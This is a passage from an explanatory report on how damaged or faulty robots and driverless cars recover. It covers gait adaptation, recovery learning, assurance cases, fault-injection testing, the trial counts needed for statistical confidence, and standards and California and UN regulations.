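| Two legs missing | 0.05 m/s | 0.17 m/s |

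In the four damaged conditions, the search took a median of 66 seconds and eight trials. The robot regained 53 to 75 per cent of its best undamaged speed without diagnosing what had broken. A robot arm tested with 14 combinations of joint faults usually found a way to drop a ball into a bin in less than 30 seconds.

Later work has tried to avoid experimenting on the damaged robot. *Evolutionary Gait Reconfiguration in Damaged Legged Robots* (2025) describes a search in simulation for a gait to suit a particular leg loss. A real six-legged robot with one or two legs missing walked using gaits found this way, but veered off course more than the simulation had predicted. *Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs* (2025) describes a controller that was trained on simulated robots with different limbs removed and uses recent sensor readings to choose movements. Researchers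 tested it on a physical robot in three states absent from its training: without one hind limb, without both, and with only one module left. Each time, the robot moved farther forward with this controller than with the original one.

A fast gait may swing from side to side, so speed is a poor measure of success in a corridor. *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage* (2026), a simulation study, combines scores for speed, straightness, energy use and stability. A gait scores zero if the robot is stable less than 95 per cent of the time. As would happen in service, the damage occurs mid-stride and nobody resets the robot's position.

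### Learning to undo a mistake

A robot can also fail when none of its parts are broken, for instance by knocking over the cup it was supposed to fill. This is a common problem for vision-language-action (VLA) models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025), a review, found that most such systems treated a failure as the end of the task. Their training examples mostly show people doing the job correctly, so the models learn little about how to recover when something goes wrong.

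High success rates can hide this weakness. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026) reports that the best models succeed almost every time on LIBERO, a widely used simulated test. It introduces more than 2,000 scenarios that start from a failure, where the robot may need to repeat or change an action, or restore an object or the robot's surroundings. In *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, Yu and Qiu (2026) ran four models for 320 episodes on a cheap physical robot arm. The models differed widely in how well they recovered, and the main source of failure was unstable execution, such as losing hold of an object.

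Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Recova*, gave robots separate learned controllers for the task and for recovery. A coding agent, which is a language model that writes and runs programs, first practises failures and corrections in a digital twin, a simulated copy of the workstation. On the real robot, recovery works like this:

1. A model that interprets images and text watches the task. If something goes wrong, it names a remedy, such as pushing down a stuck ring.
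2. If the recovery controller has learned that remedy, it gets a fixed amount of time to carry it out.
3. The monitoring model compares the scene with pictures from the start and decides whether the task can begin again.
4. If no remedy works, a person demonstrates one, and the recording becomes training data.

Liu and colleagues tested each setup 20 times on each of the four tasks: packing a pencil box, stacking rings, drawing a mahjong tile, and discarding one. The original task controller succeeded in 19 of its 80 trials. After more training on successful runs and human demonstrations, it succeeded in 62, and with the recovery skills switched on, it succeeded in 70.

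Most of the improvement therefore came from the robots making fewer unrecoverable mistakes. The recovery skills added eight successes, with gains on every task, but a standard statistical test would not rule out chance. The robots had to deal only with their own mistakes, such as a jammed pencil, not with broken motors or sensors.

The robot also needed less human help. On the tile-drawing task, a person took over in seven of eight episodes in the first round of training and in none of seven in the fourth. Seven episodes are too few to show that the robot no longer needs help, since a robot that needed help in 35 per cent of episodes would still have about a 5 per cent chance of getting through seven without it. In a later session with four robots, the task controller completed 22 of 31 episodes, and people were in control for 11 per cent of the total robot time.

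### When another attempt does more harm

Retrying is useful after a slip, but Liu and colleagues note that after a jam, simply running the task controller again often leaves the obstruction in place. Yu and Qiu describe robots that repeat an action without making progress, and others that continue as if a failed grasp had worked.

Each failed attempt is also evidence that the next one will fail. Suppose a hospital robot fails to lift a tube of blood from a rack. Half of such failures are slips, which a retry fixes 80 per cent of the time, and half are jams, which a retry never fixes. The first retry works 40 per cent of the time. If it fails, a jam is more likely to be the cause, so the second retry works only 13 per cent of the time. If that fails too, the third works only 3 per cent of the time.

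Suppose each retry has a 2 per cent chance of breaking the tube, and a broken tube is ten times as bad as leaving it in the rack. The expected harm of a retry is 0.02 × 10 = 0.2, in units of one failed pickup. The expected benefit is 0.4 for the first retry and 0.13 for the second, so the robot should retry once and, if that fails, call for help. Recova has a similar limit. After two consecutive interventions on a task, a person demonstrates the whole next attempt. The robot also needs a limit on force, because one hard push can break the tube.

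The same concern applies to trying out gaits. In each of the eight trials on a broken leg, the robot could fall or worsen the break, and the search by Cully and colleagues rewards only speed.

### How adaptation can invalidate an approval

Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, warn that a system can invalidate its accepted assurance case by learning or adapting in operation. For example, the hospital's case may rely on braking tests in which both wheels responded normally. If an adaptive controller now sends one wheel three times the usual command, those tests no longer apply to the robot, even if it drives well.

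DARPA's *Researchers Develop Missing LINC to Help Vehicles Adapt to Unknowns* (2024) describes how a robot finished a course after high winds damaged its treads during the Sandia tests. It positioned its body like a sail so that the wind helped push it up a slope. DARPA counts such behaviours as pleasant surprises, but they concern people responsible for assurance, because nobody has checked what the robot would do if the wind changed while a person stood nearby. When DARPA (2021) announced the programme, its manager, John-Francis Mergen, said that modifying a system changes its safe operating limits.

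Engineers can rarely repeat the original tests every time a robot changes. Researchers at the University of Tulsa, who have developed assurance methods for adaptive systems, note that testing and formal analysis usually take too long to run during operation. Engineers can instead restrict what the robot may change, keep recalculating how far to trust it, or approve in advance the procedure it uses to change.

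### Adapting within a verified envelope

An envelope is a set of limits within which engineers have shown that the machine behaves acceptably. Lupu and colleagues prove that their controller quickly brings the vehicle's tracking error within a fixed bound and keeps it there. If the planner keeps every path farther than this bound from walls and people, the vehicle should not hit them, whatever values the controller learns.

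The proof assumes that the vehicle still has enough control over its movement and that the model's remaining error stays bounded. A track that stops completely could violate the first assumption. The measured average of 7 cm is well within the 25 cm clearance, but it doesn't show that the maximum is. The controller also relies on the vehicle's estimate of its own motion. At Sandia, that estimate showed false jumps in speed when the vehicle bounced over wooden wedges without the controller.

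Engineers could also let the software learn freely and use runtime assurance, with a verified fallback, to enforce the envelope. This protects people if the software learns something unsafe, but it may not protect them if the robot is damaged, because damage can weaken the fallback too. A robot with a missing leg can recover its balance from fewer positions than an intact one, so the old envelope is too large. To calculate a new one, the software has to know what has broken. Trial-and-error recovery is convenient because it doesn't need this diagnosis, so combining it with runtime assurance is harder than it appears.

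### Recalculating confidence during operation

Asaadi and colleagues express assurance as a probability, which the software updates as it runs. Their example is an unmanned aircraft that uses a camera to taxi along a runway. A neural network estimates how far the aircraft is from the centre line, and a separate probability model calculates how likely the aircraft is to be within 2 metres of it, now and up to two seconds ahead. The model also uses an alarm for unfamiliar images. If the chance of being outside the limit reaches 30 per cent, the claim of safe taxiing no longer holds. The software uses the probability to decide whether the aircraft should continue, slow down or stop.

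The 2-metre limit lies inside the edge of the runway, which leaves some time to react, so a 30 per cent threshold is less lax than it sounds. Asaadi and colleagues chose the threshold using their industrial partners' engineering judgement, to balance the risk of running off the runway against the risk of stopping too often.

In a simulated test under an overcast midday sky, the neural network detected only 1 per cent of the situations in which the aircraft was too far from the centre line. The probability model detected 99 per cent, but it also raised a false alarm in 20 per cent of the situations in which the aircraft was close enough.

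This is useful protection against a network that is confidently wrong, but it guarantees only a warning, and the warning's reliability depends on the accuracy of the probability model. Asaadi and colleagues built that model from about 37,000 simulated images and describe their validation as incomplete. If a burst tyre changed how the aircraft steered, the model would keep predicting the movements of an undamaged aircraft until somebody updated it.

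A probability also can't replace the written argument, which Asaadi and colleagues prefer to revise between missions because it is meant to convince people. A framework from the University of Tulsa goes further by running two linked loops, one to adapt the system and the other to update its security assurance cases.

### Approving the procedure for change

RoboSAPIENS, a European project on robots that adapt themselves, adds a check to a standard control loop. The robot monitors itself, analyses the problem, plans a change, checks it and only then carries it out. *Human-in-the-Loop Uncertainty Analysis in Self-Adaptive Robots Using LLMs* (2026) explains that the check, called "Legitimate", tests each proposed change against the safety requirements. An approver could assess this procedure once, instead of every change it produces.

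This can guarantee that no change takes effect without passing the agreed tests, but whether the change is safe depends on those tests. *UAMTERS* (2026), from the same project, says researchers have focused more on generating tests for adaptive robots than on how good those tests are. It proposes mutation analysis, which means planting small faults to see whether the tests catch them. The number of possible changes can also grow enormously as sensors, software and surroundings vary, according to *Out of Distribution Detection in Self-adaptive Robots with AI-powered Digital Twins* (2025). The approach is still young, and RoboSAPIENS was in an early phase of building the loop into its robots' software when *Search-based Generation of Waypoints for Triggering Self-Adaptations in Maritime Autonomous Vessels* (2025) appeared.

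Damage makes the check harder because a simulation of the intact robot gives wrong results. The check would pass the standard six-legged gait, which barely moves a robot with a missing leg, and might reject a limp that works. It therefore needs an up-to-date model of the damaged robot, and it has to finish before the robot must act.

Testing a learned change before the robot uses it is easiest when learning happens in rounds. Recova keeps its controllers fixed while the robots collect data and retrains the controllers afterwards. A new skill becomes available once the recovery controller has trained on it. A hospital could then run its own tests and revise the assurance case before the robot goes back to work. An adaptive controller that runs 20 times a second has no such pause, so the hospital would have to approve the full range of adjustments in advance and decide what the robot should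 do at the limits of that range.

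## How is recovery tested, and how much do the tests prove?

A hospital needs evidence that a robot's recovery will work each time it approves the robot, including after an update. Caldas's doctoral thesis, *From Chance to Choice* (2024), still describes verifying resilient behaviour as an open challenge. The task is easier if engineers write down exactly what the hospital wants to believe, split it into parts, and ask which test could support each part.

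### An argument for one lost lidar

Take the claim "after loss of its lidar the robot recovers acceptably". Suppose "acceptably" means that the robot reaches an alcove within two minutes, touches nobody, and returns to normal speed only when the lidar works again. The claim then depends on four sub-claims:

| Sub-claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The robot detects the loss in time | Runs with each way a lidar can fail, recording the delay before the alarm, plus fault-free runs to count false alarms |
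| It picks the right response | Runs in open corridors, lifts and fire doorways, compared with responses that engineers agreed beforehand |
| The response works in the degraded state | Drives on the real robot without lidar, on wet floors, in poor light and with worn tyres |
| It resumes only when fit | Runs in which the lidar stays dead, comes back briefly, or comes back pointing the wrong way |

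A tester who only unplugs a robot's lidar may be testing the easiest case. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of programs that add faults to recorded sensor data. In one, the failed lidar sends an empty scan, which software can spot easily. In another, the lidar freezes and repeats its last good scan, so a corridor that was clear a moment ago still looks clear to the robot. A third delays the data by up to eight scans, or 0.8 seconds at ten scans a second. A robot moving at 1.5 m/s travels 1.2 metres in that time.

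Suppose the tests give success rates of 0.99 for detection, 0.95 for choosing the response and 0.98 for carrying it out:

0.99 × 0.95 × 0.98 ≈ 0.92

About 8 lidar losses in 100 would end badly, although each step looks reliable by itself. Improving the choice of response would help more than improving detection. Raising the probability of choosing the right response to 0.99 would lift the overall probability of success to 0.96, while raising the probability of detection to 0.999 would lift it only to 0.93. The fourth sub-claim applies later, because a robot can reach the alcove safely and then set off again with a faulty lidar. If the robot is right 97 per cent of the time about whether to set off, the probability of success for the whole episode drops to 0.89.

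Multiplying is valid only if each figure is the chance that a step succeeds once the earlier steps have succeeded. The 0.98 has to come from runs that start at the speed and distance from people that the robot would have after a real detection. If engineers test the wall-following program from a standstill, the figure will probably be too high, because a late alarm leaves the program less room.

*Using Resilience to Inform Autonomous System Reliability Assessment* (Gorman and Payne, 2019), a paper about autonomous ships, makes a related criticism of fault trees, the diagrams engineers use to combine the probabilities of separate faults into the probability that a whole system fails. Gorman and Payne argue that fault trees don't properly account for mechanisms that contain faults and restore function, and that reliability measures should include the interactions between contributing factors.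 The hospital should therefore also test the sequence from start to finish, and use the multiplication mainly to find the weakest part.

### Causing faults on purpose

Testers can inject faults in simulation, on a rig with the robot's real computer, or on the complete robot. Simulation is the cheapest and can't hurt anyone. The toolkit by Possenti and colleagues has 94 fault routines for cameras, lidar and radar, most with four levels of severity. It labels every altered frame, so a tester knows exactly when the fault began and can measure how long the monitor took to detect it. However, a recording carries on as before even if the robot brakes, so tests on recorded data suit the detection sub-claim but provide little evidence about the response. Testing the response requires a simulator in which the robot's actions change what happens next.

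A simulator may still miss problems in the robot's own electronics, such as late messages or an overloaded processor. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, the real onboard computer runs the robot's software while a simulator supplies the sensor data and receives the commands. Yuan and Kurdahi (2026), in *FaultGene*, report results from such a rig for a self-driving system whose cameras lost some of their frames. These are the shares of runs in which the car completed its task:

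| Camera frames dropped | Following a vehicle | Sharp turn | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.6% | 100% | 97.1% |
| 2% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 87.5% |
| 5% | 97.9% | 96.3% | 73.8% |
| 10% | 94.2% | 88.8% | 54.6% |

Testing only vehicle following would have made the system look robust. A hospital could make the same mistake by testing the crawl in an empty corridor but never past a moving bed. The rig also let testers flip individual bits in the computer's processors. Errors in the control software did the most harm and errors in perception the least, probably because a control error directly affects the steering and brakes.

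FaultGene is a language model that Yuan and Kurdahi trained to write such tests. They estimate that it cuts the preparation for each type of fault from 12 hours to 10 minutes. The generated tests put the three manoeuvres in the same order of difficulty as the handmade ones, but with 10 per cent of frames missing, overtaking succeeded in 62 per cent of runs in the generated tests and 55 per cent in the handmade ones. The generated tests are therefore good enough for deciding what to test first, but not for supplying a number for the assurance argument.

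Testers have to run the complete robot to see how its brakes and tyres behave on the hospital's floor. These runs are slow and can be dangerous, so testers usually do few of them and choose them carefully.

Testers at every level must also decide what counts as a pass. Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions*, tested how small drones switch between flight modes and emergency routines. If a drone ordered to hold its position completes its mission instead, a simple test would wrongly record a success. Their software therefore sorts runs into passes, failures and invalid tests, in which the intended conditions never arose. A run would likewise be invalid if the hospital robot happened to be parked when the tester cut its lidar.

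### Searching for the worst fault

A lidar can tilt by any angle, in any direction, at any moment, and most combinations may be harmless. Automated search looks for the ones that aren't. Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, applied a genetic algorithm, which improves candidate solutions by combining and altering the best ones, to Baidu's Apollo driving software. It works like this:

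1. Run a simulated traffic scenario without a fault, and keep it only if the car drives safely.
2. Create several versions of one fault, such as a lidar tilted by different angles, and run the scenario with each.
3. Score each version by how much closer it brings the car to a collision and how far it pushes the car off its usual path.
4. Combine and alter the most harmful versions, and run the scenario again.
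5. Stop when the four worst versions stay the same for three generations.

Tian and colleagues tested 16 types of camera fault and 8 types of lidar fault in 100 scenarios each, and repeated the experiment ten times. A tilted lidar caused safety violations in an average of 95 of the 100 scenarios, compared with fewer than one for a tilted camera. A broken camera lens caused violations in 34, and dust on the lens in about 2. Apollo combines both sensors, but it relies directly on lidar distances to avoid obstacles, so the camera could not make up for a lidar that pointed the wrong way. The search found more violations than random sampling with the same number of fault versions.

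The algorithm was looking for the most harmful tilts, so the figure of 95 doesn't mean that a tilted lidar is dangerous 95 per cent of the time. A rate for the assurance argument has to come from faults drawn at random, as they would occur in service. The definition of a violation covers collisions, speeding and running red lights, but also blocking other traffic and failing to reach the destination. A car that noticed the fault and parked safely could count as a failure, whereas the hospital would accept a robot waiting in an alcove. The experiment also didn't test whether the car could return to service afterwards.

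Tian and colleagues then tried to reproduce some of the failures on a real car. They covered parts of the camera lens with paper, scattered confetti on it, tilted or moved the lidar, and shone a powerful torch at both sensors. They used cardboard boxes to represent other road users. On average, 60 per cent of the selected failures recurred with the covered lens, about 80 per cent with the displaced lidar, and 92 per cent with the torch.

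This is strong evidence that the search finds real weaknesses. But the team tested the real car only with faults that had caused failures in simulation, so the results don't show how often a fault that looks harmless in simulation causes a failure on the road. A hospital needs to know that rate before it can rely on a pass in simulation.

### How many trials are enough?

Small experiments give only a rough estimate of how often a system recovers. *SLAM-Based Navigation and Fault Resilience in a Surveillance Quadcopter* (2025) reports that a drone detected a simulated rotor failure after 1.3 seconds on average and recovered in 8 of 10 runs. With so few runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true recovery rate is about 44 to 97 per cent.

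Suppose the hospital wants 95 per cent confidence that recovery fails in under 1 per cent of cases. If the true failure rate were exactly 1 per cent, the chance of n independent trials without a failure would be 0.99ⁿ. The hospital needs enough trials to make that chance 5 per cent or less:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

It therefore needs 299 trials, all successful. If one fails, it needs 473 in total, with no second failure. To show a failure rate under 1 in 1,000, it needs 2,995 trials without a failure. A reliable robot can also fail the 299-trial test by chance. A robot that fails once in 1,000 recoveries on average has a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once in 299.

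Yuan and Kurdahi allow 12 minutes for each run on their rig, including setup. At that speed, 299 runs take about 60 hours, which is easily manageable for a manufacturer. But those runs would test only one type of fault in one version of the software, and 299 runs with a real robot on a working ward would be much harder to arrange.

Testing the parts separately still takes many trials. If detection, choice and response each complete 299 trials without a failure, the hospital can claim a reliability of at least 0.99 for each, and at least 0.97 for their product. Each of the three figures has up to a 5 per cent chance of being too high, so the hospital can be sure of only 85 per cent confidence in the product. If it instead runs 299 trials of the whole sequence without a failure, it can claim at least 0.99 with 95 per cent confidence, though a failure would be harder to trace.

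### Repeats that add little

The calculation works only if the trials are independent, and simulator runs rarely are. A simulator started with the same settings and random numbers produces the same run each time, so 299 repeats count as one trial.

Small variations may not help much either. In one test by Chambers and colleagues, a drone received an order to hold its position during take-off. When the order came after one to five seconds, the drone failed in 65 per cent of 20 runs. Although the failures looked random, the team found that they depended on the drone's flight mode when the order arrived. The drone failed every time in one mode and never in the other, so the 65 per cent reflected how often the order had arrived in the bad mode. If a tester had run 299 trials in the good mode, the drone would have passed them all and the tester would have learned nothing about the bad one.

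The hospital could make the same mistake with corridors. Suppose it runs 300 trials, 30 in each of ten corridors, and the corridor alone determines the result. It then has only ten independent trials. Even if the robot succeeds in all ten corridors, the failure rate across similar corridors could be as high as 26 per cent at the same level of confidence. A better test draws a new combination of corridor, lighting, floor, load and timing for each run, in the proportions the robot will meet at work. Runs from a search for the worst fault don't count towards the 299, because the search algorithm picks each new fault based on earlier results.

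Running more trials also can't make up for a fault that is simulated inaccurately. Possenti and colleagues simulate faults with routines that imitate the symptoms without modelling the physics. They have not yet calibrated their severity levels against damaged sensors, and they want users to read the results as "sensitivity evidence rather than as quantitative safety figures".

Real faults may also occur together. A small crack in a camera lens can let in moisture, which condenses and scatters the light. A knock can shift a sensor while its readings still look normal. The toolkit includes nine combined faults of this kind, but its designers derived them by combining single faults, not from records of real breakdowns. A corroded connector may also fail intermittently, cutting out for half a second each time the robot rolls over a door sill. This is a much harder test of the rule for resuming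 normal speed than unplugging the lidar once.

### Disturbances nobody thought of

Resilience is supposed to cover surprises, but all these tests can include only disturbances that somebody thought of. Even a search algorithm explores only the range of faults that engineers gave it. *Resilience and Antifragility of Autonomous Systems* (Burton, Calinescu and Mirandola, 2024), a report on a seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, says that resilient autonomous systems must keep providing the required function despite both anticipated and unforeseen disturbances. One group at the seminar described a controller that can respond to every disturbance in some set E but may have no solution for a disturbance outside it. By this account, 299 clean trials are evidence only about how the system handles disturbances in E.

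No test fully answers this, but there are four useful partial replies, and each supports a different claim.

Engineers can test effects instead of causes. Nobody can list everything that might make a lidar fail, but the robot's software receives only a limited range of symptoms: no data, frozen data, late data, missing patches or wrong distances. If the robot recovers from each symptom, the hospital can claim that it will recover from an unknown cause that produces the same symptom and changes nothing else. The claim may not hold if the cause has other effects. For example, a burst pipe could disable the lidar and also flood the floor, which would lengthen the braking distance. Testing combinations of effects helps, although their number grows quickly. A different group at the Dagstuhl seminar, using the example of a robot in a hospital emergency department, also proposed describing recovery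 by its effects, such as how long performance stays below an acceptable threshold.

The hospital can also have a separate team choose some disturbances and keep them secret from the developers until after the test. Good results are evidence that the robot can handle faults its developers didn't prepare for. But the team can choose only disturbances it can imagine, and each is a surprise only once, because developers will prepare for it next time. New combinations of familiar faults are also a weaker test than new kinds of fault. Yuan and Kurdahi tested their generator on 200 combinations that they had kept out of its training, but the scenarios and types of fault were probably familiar.

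In a staged deployment, the robot starts on one quiet ward, at low speed and with an attendant, and gets more freedom as it builds up a record. This exposes the robot to disturbances that nobody chose. If it works for 3,000 hours without a serious surprise, the hospital can be 95 per cent confident that such surprises happen less than about once in 1,000 hours, provided that the conditions stay the same. The estimate therefore does not apply to the next ward, and may not apply to the same ward next winter.

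Staged deployment also can't replace fault injection for rare faults. If a lidar fails once in 10,000 hours, the hospital would need about 3 million robot-hours to see 299 failures. Fifty robots working day and night would take nearly seven years.

The last reply is to keep monitoring the robots in service. Lee Barford of Keysight Technologies, a maker of test equipment, argued at the seminar that robots should report indicators of resilience that relate to their requirements, while using little data in normal operation. For the hospital, these might include how long a robot takes to reach the alcove after each alarm and how often staff had to free a robot. Such records don't protect a patient who is in the corridor the first time a problem occurs, but they support the claim that the hospital will notice when recovery gets worse or a new kind of disturbance appears, and can then correct the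 robots and the assurance case.

Testing effects should come first because, of the four, it most widens what the hospital can claim before the robot starts work. The assurance case can then list the effects and combinations that the tests covered, the places they represent, and the failure rate they support. It must also state what the robot does when its monitor reports something outside that list. This robot will usually stop and call a porter, which it can do without diagnosing the problem as long as its brakes work and it is somewhere safe to stop.

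## What do standards and regulations require after a failure?

The main standards and rules thoroughly cover how a machine reaches a safe state, but they require much less about how soon it must move again or what happens when many machines stop together. A hospital robot that stops and calls a porter may satisfy its assurance case and still leave the ward without a blood sample, and a car that stops and calls for help on a road may block a bus. The technical standards are voluntary, California's rules for driverless vehicles are law, and a United Nations regulation is close to becoming law in many countries. ISO/IEC 9837 defines resilience but doesn't set a level that a machine must reach.

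### What the technical standards expect

ISO 26262, whose second edition dates from 2018, covers hazards caused by faults in a road vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. Engineers work out how long a fault can last before somebody could get hurt, and the vehicle has to detect the fault and reach a safe state within that time. If it can't, the standard requires "emergency operation", which keeps the risk acceptable until the vehicle reaches a safe state. For example, a car whose steering motor fails on a motorway may need a second motor for the minute it takes to reach the hard shoulder, but not for the rest of the trip. The evidence consists of fault analyses and tests, including fault injection, and the standard requires more evidence where a failure would be more dangerous.

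ISO 21448 (2022) deals with harm that occurs when nothing has broken, such as when a working camera system misclassifies a reflection as open road. Restarting the camera would not help, so engineers have to improve the function or restrict where the car may use it, show that the remaining risk is acceptable, and keep looking for new hazards after the car goes on sale. ISO/TS 5083 (2025) addresses harm both with and without a fault in automated driving. It covers cars with a driver who can still take over and cars that must reach a minimal risk condition by themselves.

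UL 4600, first published in 2020, applies to autonomous products in general. It requires the developer to argue in a safety case, an assurance case about safety, that the product is acceptably safe, including when parts of it have failed. It sets no maximum stopping distance or failure rate. An independent assessor checks the argument. Once the product is in service, the developer also tracks indicators that would reveal a mistake in the argument, such as how often a car stops in a traffic lane.

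The University of York's 2022 guidance, Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE), is also built around a safety case and would suit the hospital robot. One stage covers hazardous failures, and another covers operation outside the conditions the system was designed for. A developer who followed it would have to explain what the robot does both when its lidar breaks and when smoke fills the corridor.

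ASTM F3269 covers runtime assurance for aircraft. Most of the evidence must cover the monitor, the switch and the recovery function. An aircraft that meets the standard should stay within its safety limits, but it may not complete its mission. For example, a delivery drone's recovery function may be to land in the nearest clear field without delivering its parcel.

None of these six documents is binding by itself, but a hospital can write one into a purchase contract, and a regulator can refer to one in a rule.

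### California's safety case

The rules for commercial service in the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) *Order to Adopt* require a description of a safety case that covers functional safety, safety of the intended function, AI safety, cybersecurity and operational safety. The manufacturer must address each area "in accordance with relevant standards and best practices", but the DMV does not choose a standard. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, and ISO 21448 covers safety of the intended function.

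California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that no single safety standard covers automated driving, so manufacturers should say which standards they applied and how their evidence supports their safety case. They don't have to submit all the evidence, which may be bulky and highly technical. This flexibility is sensible while the methods are still changing, but two companies can satisfy the rule with very different definitions of a successful recovery, which will make them hard for the DMV to compare.

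A car maker must also complete at least 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it applies for commercial deployment in California, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). For heavy vehicles, each minimum is 500,000 miles.

These distances are too short to show much about rare failures. If a driverless car covered 50,000 miles without getting stuck, the manufacturer could be 95 per cent confident that it gets stuck less than once in about 16,700 miles. At that rate, a fleet of 100 cars that each drive 150 miles a day could still have nearly one stuck car a day.

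### Does a stop in the traffic lane count?

The definition of a minimal risk condition allows a stop in a traffic lane. California's older rules described the condition as a "low-risk operating condition", which could in principle include driving slowly. California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), a January draft of the new rules, changed this to a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The new wording comes from J3016, a dictionary of driving automation from the engineering body SAE International. The notes in J3016 allow either a stop in the vehicle's current path or a longer manoeuvre to leave the lane or return to a depot.

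California has a separate requirement for where a car stops. An applicant must describe how its car comes to a controlled stop after a failure that would endanger people. This includes how the car moves a safe distance from the traffic lanes "to the extent practicable", and which systems keep it going until it reaches a place where it can make that stop. This is a limited requirement for fail-operational design, since a car that loses a sensor in a tunnel may have to drive on to the exit.

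In practice, the manufacturer's engineers decide beforehand what counts as a practicable place, the car applies their rules on the road, and the DMV reviews the manufacturer's description when it considers the permit. The car may also depart from traffic law when necessary to make people safer, so it could cross a solid line to get out of the way.

These provisions set no time limit for clearing the car. A separate term, "vehicle immobilization", covers a driverless vehicle that has stopped in an active travel lane, cannot continue driving itself, and needs a person to drive it, either on the spot or remotely. One stop can therefore be both a minimal risk condition and an immobilization. Applicants must report every immobilization from the previous 12 months, which gives them a reason to avoid such stops.

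But under this definition, a ten-minute stop in a lane doesn't seem to count as an immobilization if the car drives off by itself once a remote assistant confirms that it may proceed. The stop holds up traffic just as much, but nobody has to drive the car.

The data also leave out successful recoveries. An application for a driverless car includes its test miles, collisions, hard braking and immobilizations. For cars that still need a person ready to take over, the manufacturer must report system failures instead of immobilizations, and the California DMV requires this only when a test driver took over. A driverless car that loses a camera and reaches the kerb unaided therefore adds nothing to these figures. The DMV can calculate how often cars get stuck per mile, but not how often they recover after a fault, unless the manufacturer includes this in its safety case.

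GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a service that tracks vehicle regulations, lists a change to one table in the draft UN regulation that replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". The new term is more modest, and "mitigated" is more accurate for a car that has stopped in a live lane, because the stop has reduced one risk and may have created another.

### Remote assistants and emergency services

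California distinguishes remote assistants from remote drivers, who steer or brake the car themselves. Under the January draft, an assistant must hold a driving licence and have training and certification for each type of request the manufacturer assigns. The manufacturer decides how many assistants it needs, but must describe to the DMV how it determines that number and how it assigns requests.

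The adopted rules for commercial service require a backup communications network and a description of what the car can do if the link gets worse or fails. They also require the manufacturer to explain how it will deal with cars that have reached a minimal risk condition, including the roles and responsibilities of its staff. The rule doesn't cover how many people will be available or how quickly they will respond.

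The requirements for responding to emergency services are much more precise. They have applied since 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* (2026). The legal blog Inside Global Tech reports that, since the same date, police have been able to send a manufacturer a notice when one of its cars appears to break a traffic law.

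| Event | What the manufacturer must do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| An emergency official phones the dedicated line | Have someone who knows the car's situation answer | 30 seconds |
| An official at the scene uses the car's voice link | Connect the official to remote staff | 30 seconds |
| An official declares an area off limits | Direct the fleet to leave or avoid it | 2 minutes |
| Police send a notice of an alleged traffic violation | Respond to the notice | 72 hours |

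Remote staff must also be able to immobilize the car, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs. A firefighter who finds a driverless car blocking the entrance to a burning building should therefore be able to reach someone within half a minute who can get it moved, provided the car can still move. The two-minute limit applies only to sending the instruction, so a car with a failed steering motor will stay in the restricted area even if the message arrives on time.

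The 30-second limits cover calls from emergency officials, not requests from cars. If 20 assistants each need 30 seconds to answer a car's request, together they can answer 40 a minute. If 400 cars send requests at once, the last car waits ten minutes, even if other staff answer every call from the fire service on time. Woods describes this kind of saturation, and the rules on emergency calls would not reveal it.

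### Getting back on the road

Returning a car to service is mostly the manufacturer's responsibility. Under the January draft, a safety case includes the processes for tracking damage, inspecting vehicles and returning them to service, but the draft doesn't specify which tests a repaired car must pass. The equivalent for the hospital robot would be a written procedure for checking a new lidar, and the hospital could decide how strict to make it.

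The adopted rules are more detailed for privately owned cars. The owner's manual must explain how the driving system will behave if sensor damage degrades its performance, and what the owner should do about it. If the manufacturer releases a validated update that improves safety or reflects a change in traffic law, it must not let the system drive on public roads until the owner's car has the update. This protects other road users from known problems, but it also means that a car with working sensors and brakes can lose automated driving because an update hasn't been installed.

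The DMV can also restrict or stop a whole service. It may reduce the number of cars, the area, the hours or the permitted weather, or require a safety driver. It can act immediately if it finds an imminent hazard. The manufacturer then submits data on how it has dealt with the problem, and the DMV must lift the restriction once it is satisfied. A restriction resembles a degraded mode for a company, since a fleet with a fault that appears only in heavy rain can keep working on dry days. But the conditions for lifting it are open-ended, so the manufacturer can't know in advance which test it has to pass.

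### Federal rules in the United States

The federal requirements in California's rules mostly concern the vehicle itself and what happens after a crash or defect. A car without a steering wheel or pedals must meet the federal safety standards or have an exemption. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must send California a copy of its federal defect report on the day it files the report. The DMV may immediately suspend vehicles affected by an open recall of the automated driving system.

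California also copies the June 2025 version of the federal crash-reporting order. The January draft would keep the same reporting duties in California if the federal government withdrew the order. This would help protect the data, but a car that blocks a junction without hitting anything may never appear in a crash report.

Missy Cummings, director of a robotics centre at George Mason University and a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants federal rules on remote operations, including backup for "some kind of catastrophic failure". Cyprus Mail reported her view in December 2025, after a power cut in San Francisco left driverless taxis waiting at junctions. Without a federal rule, remote staffing for robotaxis can vary by state.

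### The United Nations regulation

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, voted for a regulation on automated driving systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). As of October 2026, the regulation is not in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft, numbered 185, on 30 July, and it will take effect unless more than one-fifth of the countries in the underlying 1958 agreement object by the end of January 2027. Any country that objects, or that gives notice that it will not apply the regulation at first, can stay outside it.

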